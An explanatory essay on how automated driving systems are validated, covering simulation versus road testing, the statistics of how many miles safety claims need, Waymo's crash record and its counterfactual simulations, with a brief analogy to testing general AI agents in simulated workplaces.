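# What autonomous driving validation shows about the cost of realistic simulation for AI agents

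## What simulation replaces when a driverless car or an AI agent is tested

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving in a vehicle. Before its developers let it carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, they have to show that it is safe. They gather evidence partly on real roads and partly in simulation, where a computer replaces some or all of the world around the car. Road testing is slow and expensive, and it exposes other road users to the failures that testers are looking for. Simulation is cheaper to repeat and puts nobody at risk, but its results are useful only to the extent that the simulated world resembles the real one. Companies and public bodies that want to use general AI agents face a similar choice between real and simulated testing, but the agents' surroundings are software, colleagues and customers instead of roads and traffic.

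### What the system does, and where

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination or time of the trip. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that numbers the levels of automation from 0 to 5, uses ADS for Levels 3, 4 and 5. Level 3 still requires a person to be ready to take over, which poses a different testing problem, so ADS here means only a system that drives without such a person.

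A driverless car operates in a fast cycle. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings, and perception software identifies the road, vehicles and people in that data. Localization software estimates where the car is and how it is moving. Prediction software estimates where the other vehicles and people will be over the next few seconds, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car moves, the sensors record a slightly different scene, and the cycle repeats.

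Some developers build these steps as separate modules, while others train the whole chain, from sensor data to driving plan, as one end-to-end system. Many recent end-to-end systems still produce intermediate results, such as an overhead map of occupied space, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The choice between modules and an end-to-end system affects how much a test has to simulate. A tester can give a separate planning module a list of objects and their positions without simulating the cameras. If a system takes in raw images, the simulator has to generate them for the car to move freely in the simulated world.

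Every ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which its designers intend it to work. An ODD can specify places, weather, times of day, speeds and kinds of traffic. The European rules cover vehicles that stay within a predefined area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits self-parking cars to 30 km/h. A car in a car park at that speed meets few kinds of situation, involving ramps, tight corners and the occasional pedestrian, so a developer can hope to test most of them. A system meant for a whole city, in rain and after dark, needs evidence about far more situations, which a clean record in the car park doesn't provide.

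### The ladder of tests

Developers usually put an automated driving system (ADS) through a series of tests that involve more and more of the real world. In the cheapest tests, they replay sensor recordings from past drives and look at what the software would have done.

In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on ordinary computers and drives a simulated car through a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs that software on the computer that will go into the vehicle, connected to a simulator that imitates the signals of the sensors, brakes and other machinery. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses a whole car, which moves on a test bed or an empty track while its software receives partly or wholly simulated surroundings, so the car might use its real brakes to stop for a simulated lorry.

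On a closed track, the surroundings are physical too, but testers stage them. The European rules call for a pedestrian target that crosses the lane at 5 km/h, a cyclist target at 15 km/h, and a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. The car then moves to public roads with a safety driver, an employee who takes over when the system goes wrong. When the safety driver leaves, the system drives in public traffic with nobody in the car to correct its mistakes.

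Simulation has some advantages over road testing. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft, notes that fleets with safety drivers may need to drive thousands or even millions of miles, and that no car ever meets exactly the same situation twice. Developers therefore can't compare old and new versions of their software in identical traffic on the road, but they can easily do so in simulation. Because each method has different strengths, regulators ask for evidence from several. The global rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and to show that their virtual tools are credible (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

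*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared real runs of a small model car on indoor tracks with matching tests in software, with the physical car in the loop, and in "mixed reality", which adds virtual obstacles to the real camera image of the room. The software tests understated the variability of real driving because the simulated car moved too perfectly. Putting the physical car in the loop improved the motion but left the images artificial. Mixed reality came closest to the real runs, and differences in sensor data explained more of the divergence in behavior than differences in how the car moved. A model car in a laboratory is weak evidence about full-sized cars at speed, where brakes and tyres may matter much more.

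### Open loop and closed loop

A test can contain much real material and still leave out the consequences of the system's actions. In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded inputs and its outputs do not affect what happens next, whereas in a closed-loop test they do.

An open-loop test gives an automated driving system (ADS) a recording of a human's drive, and the system's commands don't affect the images that follow. For example, the human driver might notice traffic slowing ahead, ease off early and continue at 20 km/h with another car behind. If the ADS brakes a second too late, the next image still comes from the human's car, which had already slowed down. The distance to the traffic ahead is therefore still comfortable, and the mistake shows up only as a small difference in timing.

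If the command now moves the simulated car, the car approaches the traffic fast, brakes hard and stops. The car behind still follows its recording, so it drives into the back of the stopped car at 20 km/h. A real driver would probably have braked. To find out whether the late braking was dangerous, the testers need a model of driver behavior to control the car behind, so that it can slow down, swerve or, if the gap was too short, crash.

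*nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark built on 1,500 hours of human driving, treats these cases as three separate tasks: open loop, closed loop with replayed traffic, and closed loop with traffic that reacts. The phrase "closed loop" therefore doesn't specify whether the traffic reacts. In the European regulation, it implies that simulated objects respond to the system, which they do not do in *nuPlan*'s second task. Replay also fails for cameras, because a car that has left its recorded path needs images from a place where no camera was. *nuPlan* did not generate such images, and it offered tests on raw sensor data only in open loop.

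Replayed traffic can fail badly when the self-driving car leaves its recorded path. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 recorded scenes and sent the car along a different but plausible path while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. At least one of those vehicles collided with the car in 83.46% of the scenes. The researchers chose scenes and paths that would create a conflict, so the figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in ordinary driving. It does show that replay can't be used to test the close encounters that matter most for safety.

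Developers still use open-loop tests because they are fast, easy to reproduce and full of real sensor data. But Guan and colleagues explain that these tests evaluate a system only in situations that a human driver got into. When a system drives on its own, one small error can lead to another and put it in situations the human never faced, and an open-loop score doesn't measure whether the system can recover. The score can also penalize good driving. If the human merged at once and the system would have merged a little later, the difference counts as an error, even though merging later may have been safe.

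### The reality gap and its two harms

Even a closed-loop simulation with reacting traffic is an imperfect model of the road. Engineers call the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real test the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which maps 235 studies that measure the gap or try to narrow it, distinguishes two harms. A simulator that is gentler than reality produces false confidence, because it misses failures that would occur on the road. A simulator can also produce false alarms, failures that would not occur on the road, which lead engineers to spend time on the simulator's defects instead of the car's.

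Bergamini and colleagues found both harms in the Lyft work. They tested one planning system first in replayed traffic and then in traffic controlled by a neural network trained on 1,000 hours of driving logs. How often the planner was hit from behind differed sharply between the two tests. The researchers examined the cases one by one and found that some of the rear collisions in replay were false alarms of the kind described above. Replay also concealed a real fault. The planner had learned to associate the movement of other cars with what it should do itself, which was hard to detect while those cars repeated a recording and became apparent once they reacted.

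False confidence is harder to discover than a false alarm, because someone can review a failed test and dismiss it, but a wrongly passed test gives them no failure to review. To discover the error, the developer has to compare the simulator's results with something outside it, most directly with the expensive physical testing that the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Six parts that can be real or simulated

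As the ladder implies, a test is rarely wholly simulated or wholly real. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts and consider separately how the testers supplied each one. Planning is not among the six, because it belongs to the system under test. The table shows the usual arrangement for four kinds of test. On the public road, all six parts are real.

| Part | What it covers | Software in the loop | Hardware in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Closed track |
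|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout, weather, light | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real, but staged |
| Actors | Other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and their behavior | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Dummies and test vehicles |
| Perception | The sensors and the data they deliver | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Localization | The estimate of the car's own position and motion | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
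| Actuation | Steering, brakes, throttle and the car's physical response | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Control computer | The driving software and the machine that runs it | Ordinary computer | Real | Real | Real |

Actual set-ups depart from this pattern, and the name of a test is not enough to establish which parts were real. In the indoor experiment with the model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the driving software on a workstation in every mode, including the real-world runs, so that delays would be comparable. That was sensible for a comparison, but it means that even their "real" tests could not show anything about the car's own computer. To judge any result, readers need to know whether the part that matters for the claim was real or, if it was simulated, whether anyone has checked it. For a claim about stopping distance, the brakes and tyres must be trustworthy but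 the pedestrians can be crudely simulated, whereas the pedestrians matter more for a claim about yielding at a crossing.

### What takes the place of the road for an agent

A general agent is an AI system that carries out varied, many-step tasks by using software tools and sending messages to people. For example, an agent might rearrange hospital appointments when a doctor falls ill. It reads the booking system, applies the hospital's rules about urgent cases, writes to patients, and asks a nurse when two needs conflict. The booking system and rules correspond to the road in a driving test, and the patients and staff correspond to the traffic. Recordings have the same limit as they do in driving tests. If a human clerk offered a patient Thursday and the agent offers Tuesday, the patient's recorded reply no longer answers the message. To let the agent's actions affect what happens next, the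 testers must build a working copy of the hospital's software, whose parts can again be real or simulated, and find a person or program to play the patient.

Each of these stand-ins can be crude or lifelike. Making one more realistic takes money, computing and skilled labor, and checking that it matches reality takes further work. Testers of cars and agents therefore need to know what resources each kind of realism requires and what evidence it adds. They need to determine whether a better camera image or a more believable simulated patient would change a test's result, and which claims still require tests with real people.

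## Working out how much real exposure a safety claim needs

Real exposure means operation among real people and systems, with or without a supervisor. How much a developer needs depends mostly on how rare the failure is. A few million miles can support a claim about injuries, but a claim about deaths takes at least hundreds of millions. Those distances are a large part of why developers turned to simulation. But simulation can't fully replace real driving, because its estimates of rare events depend on frequencies measured in real traffic.

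### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a failure in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, so its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small.

The testers want to rule out a failure rate as high as r. They therefore drive until a clean record would be very unlikely for a car that bad, and "very unlikely" usually means a chance of 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

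n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

If the car completes n miles without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r. Instead of miles, n could count trips or the tasks an agent completes.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a paper from the American research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate (r = 0.0000000109), the rule requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

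The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would pass the test only one time in twenty. It is not the chance that the car is safer than a human. Even a car with half the human death rate would usually fail, because it would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have only about a 22% chance of finishing with none. If the test allows one death, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles.

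### Measuring a rate and showing an improvement

A test record with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate, testers have to see failures, and the estimate gets more precise as they see more. With x failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. For fatalities, a 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, which the 100-car fleet would need 400 years to drive.

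Regulators and the public usually want to know whether the car is safer than a human driver. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Random variation can easily obscure a difference that small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test of 5 billion miles would detect it only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 11 billion miles. If the death rate were only 5% lower, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

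The table gives their results for three kinds of event, with the time that the 100-car fleet would take.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
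| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Even these distances are optimistic, because the calculation assumes the human fatality rate is fixed and exactly known. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles became better at protecting people. The benchmark would therefore change during a test that lasted decades.

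### Why new software and new cities weaken old miles

All of this arithmetic assumes a constant failure rate, but a car's failure rate is likely to change during development. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death and then receives new planning software. The new version may be better, but it may also contain a fault that the old one lacked, which none of those miles could have revealed. If the developer discards the old miles, it has to start again from zero after every update, but counting them in full assumes that the update did no harm, which the developer still needs to show.

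*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) partly defends counting miles driven by earlier versions of the software. If a car has safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that prevent most of the learned software's errors from causing harm, its overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. For changes that could affect that rate more, the paper treats the rates before and after as two unknowns and estimates them jointly. The earlier miles then count towards the new version only as far as the developer can justify a link between the two rates.

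A new city raises the same problem even if the car hasn't changed, because its roads, weather and driving habits may produce situations that were rare or absent before. For example, none of the cities in Waymo's published record has much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

Some reliability researchers think that Kalra and Paddock framed the problem too starkly. A post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles, although nobody would develop one without extensive precautions. It suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to calculate this, called conservative Bayesian inference.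 Assessors state only the part of their prior belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure, and then work out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both that belief and the miles driven.

This approach can reduce the distance only if the prior belief is sound. Even according to the mailing-list post, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. A developer that wants to drive fewer miles therefore needs good evidence from elsewhere, such as design analysis, track tests or simulation.

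### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Researchers got usable evidence much sooner by counting events more common than deaths. In the human driving figures that Kalra and Paddock used, there were about 70 reported injuries and 174 reported crashes for every death. Counting injuries or crashes instead of deaths reduces the required test distance in the same proportion.

Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes the number of miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. The study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

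Much of the work was deciding what to count. During the study period, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, while human drivers often fail to report real crashes. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024, and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads or under manual driving, incidents that weren't really crashes, and two with no usable description, which left 736.

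They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police if it had happened in an ordinary car. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases still in dispute. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

Waymo's cars had those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The human rate excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

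The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers counted. The sample of 736 included 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars. If all 372 counted, Waymo's rate would be about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure. That comparison would be unfair, because it would include even minor Waymo incidents but only the human crashes that were reported to the police. The two rates would match if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they left out.

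The federal records allow a rough check. Across all the companies, 16% of the rejected incidents had some recorded police involvement. Adding 16% of Waymo's rejected incidents to the count would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still more than 40% below the human rate. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore uncertain, but the judgements about reporting probably don't account for all of it.

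Other limits are harder to quantify. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the study doesn't compare Waymo with a careful driver. The researchers could not match the two groups by time of day, and the urban areas they used for comparison were larger than the zones Waymo served. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, against about 8% of the human ones, and the researchers had no mileage figures to correct for that. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but 31 of its 64 crashed cars were empty, so there were fewer people who could be hurt.

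The study's results also can't be generalized to the whole industry. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### What happened in Austin

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, at 3.60 crashes per million miles compared with 3.48 for humans.

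The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo could have been anything from eight times safer than human drivers there to almost four times more dangerous. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that the company was still testing in the city and had not opened a full public service.

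By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 0.52 crashes with injuries per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.25. The earlier figure counted all police-reportable crashes, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the much better later record suggests that chance strongly affected the first result. During a developer's first few hundred thousand miles in a new city, local crash counts can't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one, so the decision to operate there has to rest on other evidence.

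### Waymo's larger record and the choice of benchmark

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five areas by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses government-published crash reports and offers the data for download, so others can repeat it.

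Unlike the IIHS study, Waymo corrects for injury crashes that human drivers don't report, and it gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These choices make a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human crashes with injuries per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Their figure covered the wider urban area, including Oakland, and had no correction for unreported crashes.

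Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark, by about 76% in the IIHS figures and 90% in its own. The periods and definitions also differ, so the benchmark explains only part of the gap between the two results. Still, for a system only slightly better than a person, a fivefold difference in the estimated risk of human driving would determine whether it looked safer than a person.

Waymo combines all its software releases in these figures because, it says, smaller groups of miles would give less statistical power. It adds that recent miles weigh most because the fleet is growing so quickly. Its total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), so it added nearly a fifth of its record in the next three months.

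However, a combined average changes slowly when one release is worse than the others. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 0.01 per million miles. If an update doubled it, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have one extra serious crash roughly every six months. Engineers would replace the software again before anyone could detect the change from serious crashes alone.

### What the miles cannot show about deaths

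The IIHS data contain no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo car in the 50 million miles studied. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. Over 50 million miles, average human drivers would therefore have about one fatal crash on average, and about a one-in-three chance of having none, so the absence of fatal crashes is very weak evidence about Waymo's fatal crash rate.

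At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. (The IIHS rate doesn't include Atlanta, where Waymo has since driven nearly 9 million miles.) Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it doesn't publish one. However, its serious-crash figures include deaths. A reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, implies that Waymo had about three serious crashes, so at most about three were fatal, unless missing police reports add to the number. Even if all three were fatal, the result would be encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

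The fall in serious injuries may not show how far deaths would fall. Waymo points out that speeding, impairment, distraction and unbelted passengers are leading causes of fatal crashes, and that its system is designed to reduce or remove them. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the remaining deaths would have different causes, so we shouldn't assume the same ratio of deaths to injuries as for human drivers. For example, a perception fault that appeared only at high speed might cause very few crashes, most of them fatal. Waymo's published comparison offers little evidence about such a fault because it covers surface streets and not freeways, where Waymo still had limited mileage.

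### What road testing costs

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 vehicles, and its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. A decade later, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet would take about 16 months to drive the 275 million miles required by the zero-failure rule, about 42 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate precisely, and more than 50 years to show a 20% improvement.

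The number of cars behind this mileage is less certain. TechSpot links to a report that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis. If those cars made up most of the fleet, each was driving about 1,000 miles a week. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes 4,200 miles a week, because its cars never stop for charging, repairs or to wait for passengers. It may therefore understate the years a fleet would need by a factor of about four, although this is only an estimate from two figures that may not describe the same month.

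Before a car can drive alone, each of these miles also needs a safety driver. At 25 mph, 275 million miles take 11 million hours, or 5,500 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. If we assume that each hour costs $40 in wages and overheads, the drivers would cost about $440 million for the zero-failure test and about $14 billion for the 8.8 billion miles. The 3.9 million miles for the corresponding claim about injuries would cost about $6 million. These totals leave out the cars, sensors, maintenance, insurance and engineers.

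A commercial robotaxi service removes the safety driver and earns fares, which makes further miles much cheaper. But those miles begin only after the developer has decided that the car can drive without supervision, so they can't be evidence for the original release. They can later show whether that decision was right, and they can support an expansion of the service.

### How importance sampling makes rare events common

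In simulation, a developer can make dangerous situations happen more often than they do on the road. To estimate the real-world failure rate from the results, the developer then has to correct for this difference in frequency. The standard method is importance sampling.

Suppose a simulated car crashes once in a million runs when the traffic behaves as it does on real roads. In plain sampling, testers simulate that traffic many times and divide the number of crashes by the number of runs. The relative error of this estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of crashes they see. For an error of 10%, they need about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million runs.

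With importance sampling, testers first record how often each situation occurs in normal driving. For a car that cuts in front, they might record how often the gap has a certain length and how often the driver then brakes with a certain force. They then draw simulated situations from an altered distribution in which short gaps and hard braking are much more common. They give each run a weight equal to the situation's probability in normal driving divided by its probability in the altered distribution. To estimate the crash probability in normal driving, they add up the weights of the runs that end in a crash and divide by the total number of runs.

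If the altered traffic raises the chance of a crash to one in a hundred, and every crash has the same weight, that weight is 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0001. In 10,000 runs the testers see about 100 crashes. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives about one in a million, the right answer. The error is again about 10%, but the testers needed only one ten-thousandth as many runs.

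In practice the weights differ. A kind of crash that is fairly likely in normal driving but rare in the altered traffic has a very large weight, so a single example can dominate the total. If the runs miss that kind of crash, the estimate is too low. The calculated error may also be misleadingly small, because it reflects only the crashes that the testers saw.

An error in the assumed frequencies is worse, because more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Suppose the testers believe the dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 trips, when it really happens once in 1,000. Their weights are then ten times too small, so they report one crash in a million when the true figure is one in 100,000.

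The fleet therefore has to drive only until the developer knows how often drivers cut in, brake hard or run red lights. These events are far more common than fatal crashes, so measuring them takes fewer miles than a statistical test based on deaths would. The method helps least with situations that are themselves extremely rare, such as a person lying on an unlit road, because the developer may have no reliable frequency to put into the weights.

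### Searching for rare failures in traffic

A cut-in has only a few variables, so testers can choose the altered distribution by hand. That becomes impractical with many vehicles over several minutes, since any of thousands of small decisions might contribute to a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues automated the choice by using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach the simulated vehicles when to make a dangerous manoeuvre.

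Nearly every moment of driving is uneventful, and such a system learns little from it. The researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they called the method "dense". They reported that it made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They also used it in vehicle-in-the-loop tests of a real automated car, on highway and urban test tracks. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu and Feng argued that the scarcity of critical events hampers both the training and the testing of driving systems. The dense method reduces the number of runs needed, but the estimate still depends on an accurate model of normal traffic.

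Many developers use a simpler approach called scenario-based testing, in which they choose a set of difficult situations and test each of them. The number of passed tests doesn't give a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show what has to be added. If the testers divide all driving into kinds of scenario, the overall probability of failure is the sum, over every kind, of its failure probability multiplied by its share of real driving:

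θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

Here θᵢ is the chance of failure in one kind of scenario and pᵢ is that scenario's share. A simulator can help estimate the θᵢ, but the shares have to come from real driving data. The shares can change when a city builds new roads or the service moves to a new area.

Chosen scenarios can find a fault faster or more slowly than ordinary driving, depending on how often the faulty kind of scenario occurs on the road. Suppose a car has one fault, which appears in only one of 100 kinds of scenario, and the testers can run 10,000 tests. If they divide the tests equally, each kind gets 100. If the faulty kind makes up 0.1% of real driving, a random sample of 10,000 scenarios from traffic would include it only about 10 times, so the chosen scenarios are more likely to reveal the fault. If it makes up 5%, the random sample would include it about 500 times and would do better.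 Zhao and colleagues find more generally that neither method is always better.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer, because faults differ widely in how often they cause harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults and barely lower the failure rate. Random miles tend to expose the faults that passengers would encounter most often.

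The simulator adds an error that more runs can't remove. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts: chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the real tests, and the simulator's own bias. More simulated runs reduce only the first part. In their example, which uses invented numbers, there are 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Doubling the simulated runs still doesn't bring the two rates close enough to meet their standard, and the simulator passes only after its developers improve it.

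Near misses are common enough for that comparison to work with 500 road tests. If the failure happened once in a million scenarios, it would almost certainly not appear in 500 road tests, or in 500 runs of a simulator that made it ten times too rare. The two results could match perfectly, and the developer would still have no direct evidence that the simulator was right about the failure the developer most needed to measure.

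## Deciding which safety claims simulation can support

Simulation alone cannot establish how often a driverless car will kill someone. It is much better for answering narrower questions, such as whether the car would have hit a van if the safety driver had not braked. Developers therefore had to decide what evidence simulation could supply for each safety claim. Waymo has published much of its reasoning.

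### Waymo's readiness decisions

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo decides that a car is ready for a particular use. The company makes a new decision whenever it wants to release new software, make a major hardware change, remove the safety driver or significantly expand the operational design domain (ODD). It first sets limits on how often various kinds of events may occur, paying most attention to those likely to cause serious harm. It then estimates whether the car will stay within each limit. Engineers and safety staff weigh the results together rather than combining them with a formula, and Waymo delays the release if they aren't satisfied.

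Part of the evidence comes from what Waymo calls simulated deployments, which estimate how the car would perform if it drove in a given area with nobody at the wheel. In one version, engineers run the new software on recordings of past drives, which takes few enough resources that individual developers can do it themselves. In the other, the car drives on real roads with a safety driver, and Waymo simulates only what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. The first version covers far more driving, but the second is more credible because the software controlled the car almost all the time. Waymo concluded that neither simulation alone nor driving alone could support a confident decision.

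Later accounts take the same position, as do the United Nations rules of June 2026. Waymo's 2022 paper on its emergency tests describes the tests as one method among several. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), a summary from outside the company, adds that Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until deployment. A decision that a system is ready is therefore a forecast that later driving can confirm or refute.

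### Replaying the seconds after a takeover

When a safety driver takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done on its own. Waymo tries to find out with counterfactual simulation, rerunning the recorded event without the driver's intervention.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated car that starts with the real car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Its software receives the recorded sensor data, and the researchers then check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.

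An overlap in replayed traffic may be a false alarm, because the other party was reacting to what the safety driver did. Whenever paths overlap, the researchers therefore replace the other party's recorded movement with a model of how a person reacts in an emergency. The model brakes or swerves after a response time, within human limits. Waymo calibrated it on recordings of real crashes and near misses, and uses different versions for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

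Waymo trusts this method only for the few seconds after a takeover. A driver can do little in that time except brake or swerve, and researchers have measured how quickly people do both. Over a longer period, the driver might change lanes, slow down or let someone in, and each choice would change what everyone else did. Modeling traffic over longer periods is a separate and harder problem.

The 2020 paper covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the Phoenix area during 2019, and 65,000 miles without them up to September 2020. It reports 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In two of the 29, the car made actual contact after the safety driver took over, but the researchers counted the simulated contact instead because the outcome was worse without the takeover. None of the 47 would be likely to cause severe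 injuries, but eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Five of those eight came from simulation, so counting only actual contacts would have made the system look considerably safer than it was.

A simulation's result can depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the other person. In one simulated crash, a driver came the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. Waymo's car stopped, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed this driver was too impaired or tired to react, which seems likely, but an alert driver might have avoided the crash. The opposite error is possible too, since a simulated driver may brake in time when the real one would have been looking at a phone.

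Even a small error rate in the simulation could matter. Only 27 takeovers led to a simulated contact, which was fewer than one in 1,000, so there were more than 27,000 takeovers in total. If the simulation had missed a contact in just one takeover per 1,000, the correct count would be roughly double. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so the true error rate is probably much smaller, but it depends on judgements about a few close cases.

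Schwall and colleagues ran these simulations with the software that was in the car at the time. A newer version was available, but Waymo had improved it partly by studying these same events, so a good result on them would have been misleading. The researchers also say that 6.1 million miles is enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor contacts, but not to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

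### Testing emergencies against a reference driver

Ordinary driving produces few emergencies, so Waymo also creates them in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme of conflicts that another road user starts, for example by running a red light. Waymo's system has to respond urgently, and the researchers compare its results with those of a reference driver, a model of a careful, competent human.

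To gather the scenarios, engineers list combinations of road user, road layout, traffic control and manoeuvre. They remove those that can't cause a conflict or that fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed to drive in. They then compare the list with police crash databases, recordings of ordinary people's driving, and events from Waymo's test fleet.

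When the company prepared to move from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its fleet data showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians there. Scenes with more than 20 people were about 50 times as common in San Francisco. Engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

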